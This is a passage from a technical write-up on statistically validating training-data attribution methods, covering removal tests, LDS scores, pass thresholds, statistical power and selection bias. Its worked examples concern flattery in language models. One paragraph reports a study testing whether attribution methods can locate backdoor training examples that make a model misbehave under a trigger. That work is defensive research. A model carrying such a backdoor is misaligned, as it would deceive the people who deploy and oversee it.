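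A developer who plans to retrain with a new seed needs to know a block's average effect over runs. If rankings from any two runs correlate at 0.08, a ranking from one run would correlate with the average effects at only about √0.08, or 0.28. Averaging the scores from ten runs would raise that correlation to about 0.68. A method could therefore get 0.99 on a test with fixed seeds and still do poorly on the standard LDS, which averages over seeds.

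### Deleting a whole format

Lee and colleagues found a pattern that held across runs. Until the model had almost learned the skill, worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented by a factor of about two or more among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. To test whether the model needed these formats, they returned to the checkpoint where it had solved 17 problems, removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, and trained on the rest eight times over. They did this for each type of data and for a random selection, with three seeds each.

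| Blocks removed | Problems solved, by seed | Mean | Difference from random | p-value | Arithmetic in remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 143, 146, 155 | 148.0 | – | – | 50.0% |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | −148.0 | < 0.0001 | 42.9% |
| Isolated facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126.0 | −22.0 | 0.015 | 42.9% |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139.0 | −9.0 | 0.076 | 42.9% |
| Descriptions in words | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 | −4.3 | 0.318 | 42.9% |
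| Web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163.0 | +15.0 | 0.017 | 57.1% |

The random control matches the number of blocks and the length of training, but not the share of arithmetic. Removing any arithmetic format leaves less arithmetic than random removal does, which may explain part of the 22-problem loss for isolated facts. Removing code traces or descriptions in words leaves the same share of arithmetic as removing isolated facts, so these are fairer comparisons, and the loss relative to them is 13 to 18 problems. Removing web text leaves more arithmetic than random removal does, which may explain part of its gain. With five comparisons, a simple correction for multiple testing requires a p-value below 0.01, and only the result for worked examples meets that threshold.

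That result is very large, but it is hard to interpret because the test problems use the same layout as the worked examples. Without the worked examples, the model may have learned neither the arithmetic nor the expected layout.

Ranking the four arithmetic formats by this loss gave the same order as ranking them by their share of the most helpful blocks. Two random orders of four items match one time in 24. A format's average score was a much worse guide. These averages were close to zero and changed sign between checkpoints, so adding up the scores of all the worked examples would not have predicted that deleting them would wipe out the skill. The researchers had used the LDS to validate the scores for removing 1% of the blocks from 100 steps of training, and this deletion was far outside those conditions.

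### Why a good LDS can come with a poor top *k*

The standard test with random halves leaves a similar gap, because nearly every random half of the flattery data contains between 455 and 545 of the top 1,000 examples. The LDS therefore tests predictions about small changes around 500, whereas a removal test reduces the number from 1,000 to zero.

A method can also get a high LDS by accurately scoring the thousands of ordinary examples in the middle of the ranking. If effects are additive and there is no training noise, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between scores and true effects over all the training examples.

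Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples each raise flattery by 5 units, and the effects of the other 9,900 are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Method A finds the 100 strong examples and scores everything else zero. Method B scores the other 9,900 exactly right but gives the strong examples zero. Method A would have a Pearson LDS of 0.45 and Method B 0.89. Yet removing Method A's top 100 would lower flattery by 500 units, compared with about 270 for Method B, so a developer who chose by LDS would pick the worse method for finding examples to remove.

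It is also a problem that the effects of training examples often don't add up. Suppose ten documents teach the same fact and any one of them is enough. A random half of the data will lack all ten about once in 1,000 draws, so a bank of 100 subsets probably won't include such a case. A ranking that put all ten at the top would get almost no credit for it in the LDS, but would succeed in a removal test. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) makes this objection about image generators. When more than half the training images contain a feature such as eyeglasses, many remain after half the data is removed, and the model can still draw it. The paper describes the LDS as removing the most influential half, but the standard test removes a random half, which leaves even more of these images. The paper proposes checking whether the top-ranked images contain the feature. This avoids the problem of leftover images,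 but doesn't show that the top-ranked images caused the model's behaviour.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) examines what adding up scores leaves out. A sum of fixed scores can't account for two sources that duplicate each other, or for two that are useful only in combination.

The main experiment used 24 groups of training data, including three interchangeable groups for each of two facts that a small transformer had to combine. The model was trained from scratch on many combinations of groups, and formulas were fitted to predict the result for new combinations. The best additive formula left 69% of the variance unexplained after 512 training runs and 67% after 1,024, so lack of data wasn't the main problem. With a formula that allowed for interactions, the unexplained share fell from 19% to 7%. Even without training noise,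 a method that explains a third of the variance has a correlation of only about 0.58 with the outcome, so the highest correlation an additive score can reach may be well below the limit set by noise.

The task was designed to contain strong interactions. When Heidari and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on invented associations between sports and music, the additive formula explained 58% of the variance and a single interaction formula explained 67%.

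Better predictions didn't reliably lead to better selections either. For ten versions of the 24-group task, each formula recommended three groups to train on, and the researchers checked whether those groups covered both required facts. The interaction formula succeeded in all ten versions after 512 runs but in only eight after 1,024, even though its prediction error had fallen by more than half. The additive formula succeeded in eight both times. A difference of two could easily be chance, and the researchers tested all the recommendations with a single training seed. But a simpler formula with interactions of up to three groups succeeded in all ten both times, even though it left 51% of the variance unexplained after 512 runs and 34% after 1,024. It only had to find one good combination, and it could do that without predicting the others accurately.

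## Where should the pass threshold be set?

Suppose the developer tests the removal of three separate random sets of 1,000 examples and gets flattery rates of 16%, 18% and 20%. Removing the ranking's top 1,000 instead gives 15%. The ranking beat all three random draws, but it passes only if this result meets the threshold the developer set in advance.

### Five kinds of threshold

The developer could choose from five kinds of threshold, and this result would pass some and fail others. For the last row of the table, we assume that the developer knows which examples teach flattery and measured a rate of 6% after removing those instead.

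| Threshold | What the ranking needs here | Does 15% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the mean of the random draws | Below 18% | Yes |
| Beat every random draw | Below 16% | Yes |
| Reach a significance level of 0.05 (t-test) | About 11% or lower | No, the p-value is 0.16 |
| Reach a minimum effect of 2 points | 16% or lower | Yes |
| Close half the gap between random and an oracle | 12% or lower | No, it closes a quarter |

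Requiring the ranking to beat the mean of the random draws, beat every draw or reach a significance level all test whether it does better than chance. These thresholds differ in how often a worthless ranking passes. Requiring a minimum effect tests whether the advantage is large enough to be useful, so the developer has to choose that minimum based on knowledge of the application.

A ranking can reliably beat chance and still be of little use. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures both properties for image generators. It measures how reliably the effect of removing the top-ranked images differs from that of random removal, and how much less a regenerated picture resembles the original. Random removal alone changes this resemblance by 2% to 3%. The paper points out that a method can score well on reliability while barely changing the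 pictures. With enough retrains, even a tiny advantage becomes statistically significant, so a developer who needs a useful ranking should require both a significance level and a minimum effect.

### How often does a worthless ranking pass?

With three random draws, a worthless ranking beats their mean about half the time. It beats all three 25% of the time, from the Monte Carlo formula 1/(1 + 3).

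Another informal rule passes a ranking that lands more than two standard deviations beyond the random mean. With three draws, the formula from the section on null distributions converts a lead of exactly 2*s* into

*t* = 2*s* / (*s*√(1 + 1/3)) = 2/1.155 = 1.73

Three draws leave two degrees of freedom, for which the tail probability has a simple form:

*p* = 1/2 − *t*/(2√(2 + *t*²)) = 0.5 − 1.73/4.47 = 0.11

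A worthless ranking therefore passes about 11% of the time if the results follow a bell curve. With very many draws, the developer would know the mean and standard deviation almost exactly, and the rate would fall to about 2%.

| Random draws | Beats the mean | Beats every draw | More than 2*s* beyond the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 4% |
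| 19 | 50% | 5% | 3% |
| Very many | 50% | Near 0% | 2% |

The false-pass rate of a minimum-effect threshold depends on how much random results vary. If they have a true standard deviation of 2 points, a worthless ranking beats the mean of three random draws by at least 2 points about 19% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 points, that rises to 33%. A developer therefore can't judge how strict a 2-point threshold is without knowing how much the results vary.

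### Positive controls and the gap to an oracle

A removal test can fail because the ranking missed the responsible examples, or because removing 1,000 examples would not change the behaviour whichever ones the developer picked. A positive control helps to distinguish these cases. The developer plants examples known to cause a behaviour, ranks the training data without using that knowledge, and checks whether the method finds them. Rosser and Lee ran such a control with a known source of harmful financial advice, alongside their tests of broader behaviours.

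The control also makes it possible to run an oracle, a retrain with the responsible examples removed. The share of the gap that a ranking closes is

share = (*R* − *A*)/(*R* − *O*)

where *R* is the mean outcome after random removals, *A* the outcome after removing the ranking's choice, and *O* the outcome after removing the oracle's. In the flattery example, the share is (18 − 15)/(18 − 6) = 0.25. A share of 0 means the ranking did no better than random, and 1 means it matched the oracle. The share can also be negative, or exceed 1 if the ranking finds influential examples that the developer didn't plant.

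This scale lets the developer compare targets measured in different units, but it is also noisy. An error of 2 points in *A* moves the share by 2/12, or 0.17. If the oracle had lowered the rate only to 16%, the same error would move the share by 1. The share is therefore worth reporting only when the oracle clearly beats random. When it doesn't, no ranking had much chance of passing, and a failure isn't evidence against the method.

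*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows why a positive control should include a random ranking and several training seeds. It tests whether methods can find backdoor examples, which teach a model to misbehave under a particular condition. In one experiment, backdoor examples made up 10.8% of the top twentieth of a random ranking. For a gradient-similarity method, the figure was 14.7% when the researchers attributed the loss on the whole response and 32.4% when they attributed the model's score for the answer. A developer who tried only the whole-response loss might have rejected a method that worked much better with the answer score. A method based on similar internal representations averaged 35.1% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 35.3 points, so a single run could have made it look very good or useless.

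Passing a positive control doesn't show that a ranking works for another behaviour. Planted examples usually come from one source and share a recognisable style, while the flattering examples in a real dataset may be scattered and hard to tell from ordinary politeness.

### Does a larger removal have a larger effect?

If a ranking works, its advantage over random should usually grow as the developer removes more of its top examples. The developer can test this with a dose-response check, named after the test of whether a larger dose of a drug has a larger effect. The developer removes the top 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, and compares each result with the results of removing the same number at random.

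Even a good ranking's advantage over random removal eventually stops growing. If 600 examples cause the flattery and the ranking puts them first, removing more than 600 brings no further benefit, while random removals gradually catch up. If the developer removes the whole dataset, the advantage is zero. A curve that rises and then levels off is therefore consistent with a good ranking. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* reports such a curve: its method improved as the share of removed images rose from 1% to 5%, with a possible plateau after 3%.

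The random curve matters just as much. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) uses attribution on models that estimate people's ages, where a disease appears as a gap between patients and healthy people. For type 2 diabetes, the gap was 0.601 standard deviations with all the training data. It was 0.603 at every level of random removal from 5% to 25%, and 0.595 after randomly removing half the data. Removing the people chosen by attribution widened the gap more than random removal did at every level, in every condition and for all ten seeds, so a smaller training set can't explain the extra widening.

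Results at different sizes are not independent tests, since the top 500 examples are also part of the top 1,000. An unrepresentative top 500 can therefore make the results at every larger size look good. The developer should choose one size in advance as the test or correct for having tried several.

### Removing the bottom of the ranking

Examples at the bottom of a flattery ranking should suppress flattery, as blunt criticism of a user's essay would. Compared with removing examples at random, removing the top examples should lower the flattery rate and removing the bottom ones should raise it.

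This sign check addresses a weakness in the ordinary test. A method might give extreme scores to any example with a large gradient, so that both ends of the list contain similar data. Lee and colleagues found the same two arithmetic formats over-represented at both ends of their rankings. If removing either end lowers flattery by the same amount, the developer knows that extreme examples matter, but not whether the method can identify which ones cause flattery.

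The check also makes a false pass less likely, and it takes one extra retrain. Suppose the developer uses three random draws and passes a ranking only if removing the top gives the lowest of the five results and removing the bottom gives the highest. A worthless ranking would pass about one time in 20 (1/5 × 1/4), compared with one time in four if removing the top only had to give a lower result than the three random draws.

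Correlation tests also need a check on signs. Matlin and colleagues warn that a rank correlation can hide reversed signs and effects close to zero. A method could rank ten groups of data perfectly and still predict that all ten help when all ten do harm. Lee and colleagues compared predicted changes in loss with the changes after retraining, and found a correlation of +0.99 in the short stretches of training where their scores were accurate. The correlation would have been −0.99 if they had misread the sign convention.

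For some methods, the bottom of the list contains irrelevant examples instead of opposing ones. Keyword search gives a score of zero to any text with no matching words, so removing its lowest-ranked examples should have about the same effect as random removal. Before running the test, the developer needs to decide which result to expect.

### What can a failed test show?

A small test can easily fail a good ranking. Suppose the developer runs *n* retrains with the ranking's examples removed and *n* with random examples removed, and the results in each group have standard deviation *s*. As with single examples, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the ranking has to lead by 1.64 standard errors. To pass 80% of the time, its true advantage has to be larger by another 0.84. The smallest difference that the test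 can reliably detect is therefore

2.5 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and 80% is a conventional target. The formula treats *s* as known, so the t-test needs a somewhat larger difference when there are few retrains.

| Retrains per group | Detectable difference, *s* known | Detectable difference with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0*s* | 2.5*s* |
| 5 | 1.6*s* | 1.7*s* |
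| 10 | 1.1*s* | 1.2*s* |
| 20 | 0.8*s* | 0.8*s* |

These figures apply when training noise is much larger than selection noise. A design with one run for the ranking and three random draws is much weaker, and can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6*s* or more. If *s* is 2 points, the ranking would need a true advantage of about 9 points over random to have an 80% chance of passing.

A failed test therefore doesn't show that the ranking is no better than random. Suppose three retrains per group give average flattery rates of 17% for the ranking and 18% for random, with *s* at 2 points. The estimated advantage is 1 point, but its 90% interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the ranking could be slightly worse than random or considerably better.

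To support a claim of "no better than random", the developer has to state the smallest advantage that would matter, called an equivalence margin. If the margin is 2 points, the claim holds when the upper end of the 90% interval is below 2. Showing that the advantage is smaller than 2 points takes about as many retrains as detecting a 2-point advantage, about 13 per group. If the interval includes both zero and the margin, the test is inconclusive, and the developer should say so.

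Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, report two null results that look alike but support different conclusions. They trained small language models from scratch, with eight seeds per condition, and put one short passage into a single training batch. Fifty steps later, models that had seen the passage had a loss on it 0.039 lower than models that had seen another passage. For a second passage, the difference was 0.044. By the end of training, neither difference was significant.

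For the first passage, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power was 0.025, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.009 to 0.028. This interval excludes the original effect of 0.039, so the effect must have shrunk. For the second passage, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079, and the interval is about −0.07 to 0.05. The original effect of 0.044 could have persisted in full and gone undetected.

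### A prediction that failed

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) stated their threshold before testing it. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and had scored 62,562 worked solutions for signs of real reasoning, such as noticing a mistake and going back. They predicted that training on the 15,607 highest-scoring solutions would beat training on the same number of random ones by more than 2 points. The scores depend only on the text, so this isn't data attribution, but the test has the same form.

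| Training solutions | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62,562 | 69.5 |
| Highest-scoring | 15,607 | 69.5 |
| Random | 15,607 | 69.0 |

In the paper's table, the selected solutions are ahead by 0.5 points, although the caption gives the advantage as −0.5. Without the random control, the selection would have looked like a success, since a quarter of the data did as well as all of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already formed a similar impression from earlier experiments, in which smaller training sets seemed to do better. They later realised those subsets came from different versions of the corpus, so subset size was confounded with source.

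The prediction failed, but the paper's heading, "Data selection does nothing", is too strong. One configuration trained with three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the selection experiment is equally noisy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and the 90% interval for the advantage runs from about −10 to 11 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the noise, but even if the standard deviation were 2.3 points, the low end of the paper's range, the interval would include a gain of 2 points.

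The 2-point threshold was also too weak for single runs. With a standard deviation of 4.4, selection with no true gain would pass 37% of the time, and selection with a true gain of exactly 2 points would pass 50% of the time. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take about 60 runs per group. The researchers acknowledged this problem and calculated that even their larger effects would need 11 to 40 runs per group, but they couldn't do even 11. In their final recommendations, they conclude only that the evidence doesn't support any data-selection method, which is a fairer reading than the heading.

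A later experiment in the same paper has a better rule. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make a model obey instructions about which language to reason in, and they fixed three verdicts before training. A rise in obedience of less than 5 points would count as no effect. A rise of at least 15 points, to at least 60%, would count as success if the model still obeyed instructions in the other direction. They would report anything in between as a response that had missed the target. Obedience rose from 44.8% to 53.9%, while a control trained on random rewards stayed at 44.1%, so the result got the middle verdict. With only pass and fail, the researchers would have had to exaggerate the result or dismiss it. However, the experiment used one seed per condition, so the error rates of the 5-point and 15-point cut-offs are unknown.

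### Which error costs more?

A significance level of 0.05 is a convention, and it makes sense only if a false pass is considerably worse than rejecting a useful ranking. When the data may be harmful, rejecting a useful ranking can be the worse error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that a model may learn from just a few mislabelled examples, so leaving some harmful data in can defeat the purpose of filtering. Removing harmless data may do little harm by comparison. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a blocklist that removed about 10% of the training data with little damage to performance on most benchmarks. This led the researchers to consider filtering too little a more common concern than filtering too much.

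The right threshold also depends on what the developer will do after a pass. Suppose half of all candidate rankings are useful, and removing examples according to a useful ranking lowers flattery by 2.5 points more than random removal does. The developer runs five retrains per group, and *s* is known to be 2 points. The table gives the average penalty per ranking tested, in arbitrary units, when one kind of error has a penalty of 10 and the other has a penalty of 1.

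| Significance level | False passes | Useful rankings rejected | Cost if rejecting a useful ranking is worse | Cost if a false pass is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 37% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 13% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The better level depends on what the developer does after a pass, even when the data are equally harmful. If the developer only deletes another 1,000 examples, the looser level is better, because a false pass wastes some data while a rejection leaves the harmful examples in place. If the developer stops searching and releases the model, a false pass leaves the harmful examples in place and gives false reassurance, so the stricter level is better.

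Removal can also damage abilities the developer wants to keep, so the threshold may need a limit on side effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports how filtering out information about weapons of mass destruction affected both harmful and beneficial capabilities. Matlin and colleagues propose a rule for choosing pretraining data that sets such limits in advance. Under their rule, a selection criterion derived from attribution has to beat the best alternative of equal total cost at *p* < 0.05, without lowering accuracy on other tasks by more than about 0.5 percentage points or raising perplexity by more than about 1%. An average accuracy drop of 0.4 points wouldn't be enough to pass, because the whole interval around that average has to be within the limit.

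The paper's rule for failure should require more evidence. It counts the paper's position as refuted at the tested model size if the criterion fails to beat the alternative on two target abilities, with at least three seeds per group. If the criterion's true advantage equaled one between-seed standard deviation, a t-test with three seeds per group would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Two independent tests would both fail more than half the time, even though the criterion worked.

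## What goes wrong when a method is chosen on the retrains that validate it?

At a 5% significance level, a worthless ranking passes one time in twenty if the developer tests only one. But most developers have several candidates. They might run EK-FAC and TRAK with a few settings each, score every version on the same retrains, and report the best one. The winning score will be too high on average, because a version is more likely to come first if it was lucky. This selection bias arises even when each test is valid and the developer reports the winning score honestly.

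### The best of many worthless methods

Suppose the developer tests *K* attribution methods, and none of them carries any information about flattery. Each method's score is then a random draw from the null distribution, which is centred on zero, but the highest of several scores is above zero on average. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.5 standard deviations above zero for ten methods and 1.9 for 20.

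In a correlation test with 50 random subsets and one query, a worthless ranking's LDS has a standard deviation of 0.14. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of the *K* methods passes at the 5% level, which is 1 − 0.95^*K*.

| Worthless methods tested | Average best score, in standard deviations | Average best LDS | Chance of at least one false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
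| 5 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 64% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 92% |

A worthless ranking scores above 0.24 only one time in twenty, but the best of 20 such rankings scores 0.27 on average. Someone who saw only the best score would probably call it significant.

Using more subsets reduces the inflation. With 2,000 subsets, the best of 20 worthless methods would have an LDS of about 0.04 on average. But the chance of a false pass would still be 64%, because the score needed to pass shrinks at the same rate.

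### When some methods really are better

Real candidates usually differ in quality, so the winner ranks first partly because it is better. Suppose ten methods have true LDS values with a standard deviation of 0.03 around an average of 0.20. The true value is what a method would score with unlimited retrains. Each measured score also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04.

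The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the winner's measured score is about 0.20 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.277. Only 0.03²/0.05², or 36%, of the variance in measured scores comes from real differences between methods. On fresh retrains, the winner would therefore keep 36% of its lead over the average and score about 0.228.

Choosing the top scorer was still sensible, since a method picked at random would score 0.20. But reporting 0.277 as the method's accuracy would be a mistake. If an older method were already known to score 0.24, that mistake could lead the developer to replace it with one that is probably worse.

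Machine-learning researchers call this problem over-fitting in model selection. In ordinary over-fitting, training adjusts a model's parameters to accidental features of the training examples, so researchers check the model on separate validation data. If they also use the validation data to choose settings, those choices can fit its accidental features too. Random error in the validation scores is harmful because it can change which setting wins, while an error that raises every score equally cannot. Trying more settings can only raise the best validation score, but an increasing part of the rise may be luck. With 100 methods instead of ten in the example above, the winner would score 0.325 on the retrains used to choose it and 0.245 on fresh ones, so the inflation would grow from 0.05 to 0.08.

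Selection bias can also make comparisons unfair. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method and runs an equally good rival only once, with its default settings. If the settings make no real difference and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.04, the new method will appear to lead by about 0.07.

### Methods scored on the same retrains

These calculations assume independent errors, but developers usually score all their methods on the same retrains. Random subsets that happen to favour one method will also favour similar ones. For two worthless methods, the correlation between their errors on a given query equals the correlation between the totals they predict for the subsets. Two versions of EK-FAC with almost the same settings will therefore tend to score too high or too low together, so testing both is hardly different from testing one.

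If the errors of every pair of worthless methods have a correlation of ρ, the average best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 averages 1.3 standard deviations above zero instead of 1.9, and the chance of at least one false pass falls from 64% to about 34%. The effective *K*, the number of independent methods that would give similar results, is then seven or eight.

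Shared retrains also make differences between methods more precise. With an error of 0.04 per method, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.057 if the errors are independent and 0.028 if their correlation is 0.75. In the ten-method example, a correlation of 0.75 would lower the winner's average measured score from 0.277 to 0.256 and raise its average score on fresh retrains from 0.228 to 0.238. The developer would make a better choice on average, but would still overstate the winner's score by about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for independent errors. The error shared by all ten methods could also make every score too high or too low by several hundredths.

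### Which choices count towards *K*?

*K* includes every version whose result could have changed what the developer reported. Versions that the developer abandoned and never mentioned count too. A setting doesn't count if the developer fixed it beforehand or tuned it on unrelated data. For an influence-based ranking, the choices include:

- **Damping:** the constant added to the curvature estimate so that the method can invert it reliably.
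- **Layers:** the parts of the model whose gradients the method uses.
- **Checkpoint:** the point in training at which it computes them.
- **Projection size:** how many numbers it keeps from each compressed gradient.
- **Normalisation:** whether it rescales gradients to equal length or adjusts for the length of the text.
- **Sign:** whether the highest or the lowest scores count as most responsible.
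- **Aggregation over queries:** whether it adds, averages or takes the maximum of the scores for different prompts.
- **Budget:** how many examples the developer removes or keeps.
- **Target behaviour:** which prompts and which measure define the outcome.

Nine choices with just two options each give 512 versions of the method. If the developer waits for the result before deciding even the sign, meaning which end of the ranking should have lowered flattery, a worthless ranking has two chances to pass, and the false-pass rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

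The controlled experiments by Yu and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. One of their tasks with invented facts concerns functions that always return the same value. In a harder version, they added distractors, one-line documents that copy the wording of the test question but describe another function. The table gives recall, the share of a function's documents that a method ranked at the top, averaged over training sets with one to 50 documents per function. Grad-Dot simply multiplies the gradients of the query and the training document.

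| Choice | Method and task | Options | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss used for the training gradients | Grad-Dot, no distractors | Cross-entropy; negative log-odds | 0.07; 0.99 |
| Combining token scores | Grad-Dot, distractors | Mean; sum; mean of the top ten | 0.05; 0.85; 0.99 |
| Projection size | TRAK, no distractors | 4,000; 126,976 | 0.36; 0.76 |
| Gradient normalisation | TracIn, distractors | None; equal length | 0.06; 0.72 |

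The choice of loss matters because cross-entropy, the usual choice, shrinks a token's gradient when the model already predicts that token confidently. Once a model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it may therefore contribute almost nothing to the score. Negative log-odds removes this shrinkage. How token scores are combined also matters, because the distractors are only about 12 tokens long. Averaging over all tokens divides a fact document's score by a far larger number than a distractor's, which favours the distractors.

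Some choices that mattered would be easy to leave out of a paper. Yu and colleagues found that padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length, could reduce Grad-Dot to chance if the model processed it as content. Other choices made practically no difference. Storing the query gradients at lower numerical precision gave EK-FAC rankings that correlated at 0.9999 with the originals.

One comparison tested seven methods with up to nine ways of scoring a document, or 61 combinations per task. If 61 methods were worthless and independent, the best would have an LDS of about 0.33 on average with 50 subsets and one query. These combinations are far from independent, and luck can't explain a rise in recall from 0.07 to 0.99 that appeared with every training seed. But the comparison shows how easily a developer could reach a large *K* while thinking they had tested only a few methods.

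Yu and colleagues adopted negative log-odds as the loss for all methods after an ablation, in which removing one component of TRAK improved results. They therefore needed evidence from elsewhere, and used an existing benchmark of real-world facts. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples, out of about 1.56 million, that it ranked highest for 50 facts, and retrained with eight seeds. Changing the loss increased the fall in accuracy from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC, and from 7 to 22 for Grad-Dot. Using only the ten highest token scores made much less difference than on the first benchmark, at most six points in either direction. The change of loss helped on both benchmarks, but the benefit of selecting tokens seems to depend on the kind of document.

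The choice of outcome measure can also change which method looks better. The keyword search BM25 retrieved 76% of the documents that annotators had marked as stating the facts, while EK-FAC with the new loss retrieved 27%. But in the removal test, removing BM25's selection lowered accuracy by only 15 points, compared with 44 for EK-FAC's. A researcher who ran both tests could make either method appear to win by reporting only the test that favored it.

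### Four things that can be used twice

A developer can reuse training runs, prompts, whole tasks or a public bank of retrains, and each kind of reuse needs a different check.

| Reused for choosing and testing | What may have favoured the winner | What an independent check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains | The particular seeds and random subsets | New training runs |
| Query examples | Quirks of the particular prompts | New prompts for the same behaviour |
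| Evaluation tasks | Features of the task, such as its answer format | A different task |
| A public retraining bank | The bank's subsets, seeds and queries | New subsets and retrains, ideally with new queries |

Suppose the developer picks the best of 20 rankings on 200 flattery prompts, then retrains with new seeds and measures flattery on the same 200 prompts. The new runs remove the luck that came from the old seeds. But if 60 of the prompts happen to be about poems, and the winning ranking mainly finds examples that affect praise for poetry, that ranking will do well again. New prompts with a more typical mix of subjects would reveal the problem.

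With public banks, the number of attempts is also unknown. If 20 research groups each test one new method on the same bank and only the group with the best score publishes, the published result is the best of 20, even though no group did anything wrong. Any luck that raised that score also carries over to methods built on the published one. Developers can't estimate this effect by counting their own experiments.

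### A public bank and 50 blocks of text

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* reuses data in several ways, some of which are harmless. Its method, EOGP, makes storing the gradients of a large training set practical. It projects each gradient onto a small number of informative directions and then keeps little more than the sign of each coordinate. For GPT-2, this reduces storage per training example from 162 MB to between 12 KB and 1,536 KB.

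The researchers computed the LDS on a public bank of 100 subsets. They scored five compression methods at five storage sizes each, plus three uncompressed methods, for a total of 28 scores. The best of 28 independent methods with no predictive value would average about 0.20 on 100 subsets and one query. The scores here are averages over several hundred blocks of validation text, so chance probably matters less. EOGP with 96 KB per example also scored higher than every rival compression method with 1,536 KB, so the main result doesn't depend on picking one winner out of 28. Because EOGP and LoGRA used the same damping factor, selective tuning of that setting can't explain EOGP's lead over LoGRA.

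The 95% intervals for these scores come from resampling the 100 subsets, so they indicate how much a score might change with other subsets. They can't correct for any tuning on the bank, because every resample uses the same retrains the tuning would have fitted.

In the removal test, the researchers took out between 50 and 300 examples, retrained with five seeds, and measured perplexity on the same 50 validation blocks they had used to produce the ranking. Reusing these blocks doesn't by itself create selection bias, because the ranking came from the original model's gradients and no retrained model influenced it. The test is a valid check of whether the removed examples mattered for those 50 blocks.

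The test measured perplexity on the first 50 of the validation set's 481 blocks. These are consecutive pieces of 512 tokens, so they probably come from only a few Wikipedia articles, and the result doesn't show whether the training examples mattered for similar text in general. Measuring perplexity on the other 431 blocks would have tested that broader claim without any extra retraining.

A less obvious kind of reuse affects the results for larger models. Retraining OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the researchers instead measured how closely each compressed ranking agreed with EK-FAC's. They chose EK-FAC as the reference because, of the methods that scale to such models, it had done best in the GPT-2 tests, and they then checked the substitute measure on the same GPT-2 results. Across the 28 versions, the LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95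 with agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 with agreement on the whole ranking.

Those correlations are encouraging, but 28 versions provide much less evidence than 28 independent tests. One version is EK-FAC compared with itself. The others include the same methods at several storage sizes, and extra storage probably improves both measures. The GPT-2 retrains were also used both to choose the reference and to justify it, so retrains of another model would provide a stronger check.

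EOGP might also have an advantage in this comparison because it uses EK-FAC's curvature estimate. The researchers tested this by giving LoGRA and another rival, GraSS, the same curvature treatment on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and EOGP stayed well ahead. The evidence for EOGP is good on GPT-2, where the removal retrains are separate from the bank. For the larger models, the evidence shows that EOGP reproduces EK-FAC's rankings, but not that those rankings predict the results of retraining.

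### Choosing a recipe by its benchmark score

Some methods search for a high evaluation score by design. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSelection, which searches for a good sequence of filters, or recipe, to apply to a fixed pool of 90,000 instruction examples. A recipe might keep examples with varied wording, then keep those relevant to the target benchmarks, then remove near-duplicates. None of the filters uses influence scores, but the search raises the same problem as choosing between attribution methods.

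AutoSelection fine-tunes a model on the output of each of 15 recipes, using earlier results to decide what to try next. It returns the recipe with the highest average score on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The paper reports that same average as its main result, so the reported score is the best of 15.

The paper reports enough to estimate the inflation for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it studies most closely. The selected recipe's scores varied across three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.47 points. If all 15 recipes were equally good, the best would look about 0.8 points better than it was (1.74 × 0.47). Real differences between recipes would make the inflation smaller. AutoSelection's reported lead over the strongest alternative was 1.69 points, so luck in the training runs could account for up to about half of it. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes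 from only three runs.

Those three runs fit this estimate. They averaged 41.61, while three separate searches had reported 42.23, 42.28 and 41.69. The average is still about a point above the strongest alternative, which scored 40.54. To their credit, Wu and colleagues put the median of the three searches in their main table instead of the highest.

The paper tests the components of AutoSelection less carefully. It compares the best of the three full searches, which scored 42.28, with a single search for each version that lacked one component. The version without the component that ranks candidate recipes scored 41.79, higher than the weakest full search, so the comparison doesn't show that the ranking component helps. The paper presents these tests as diagnostics, not as its main evidence.

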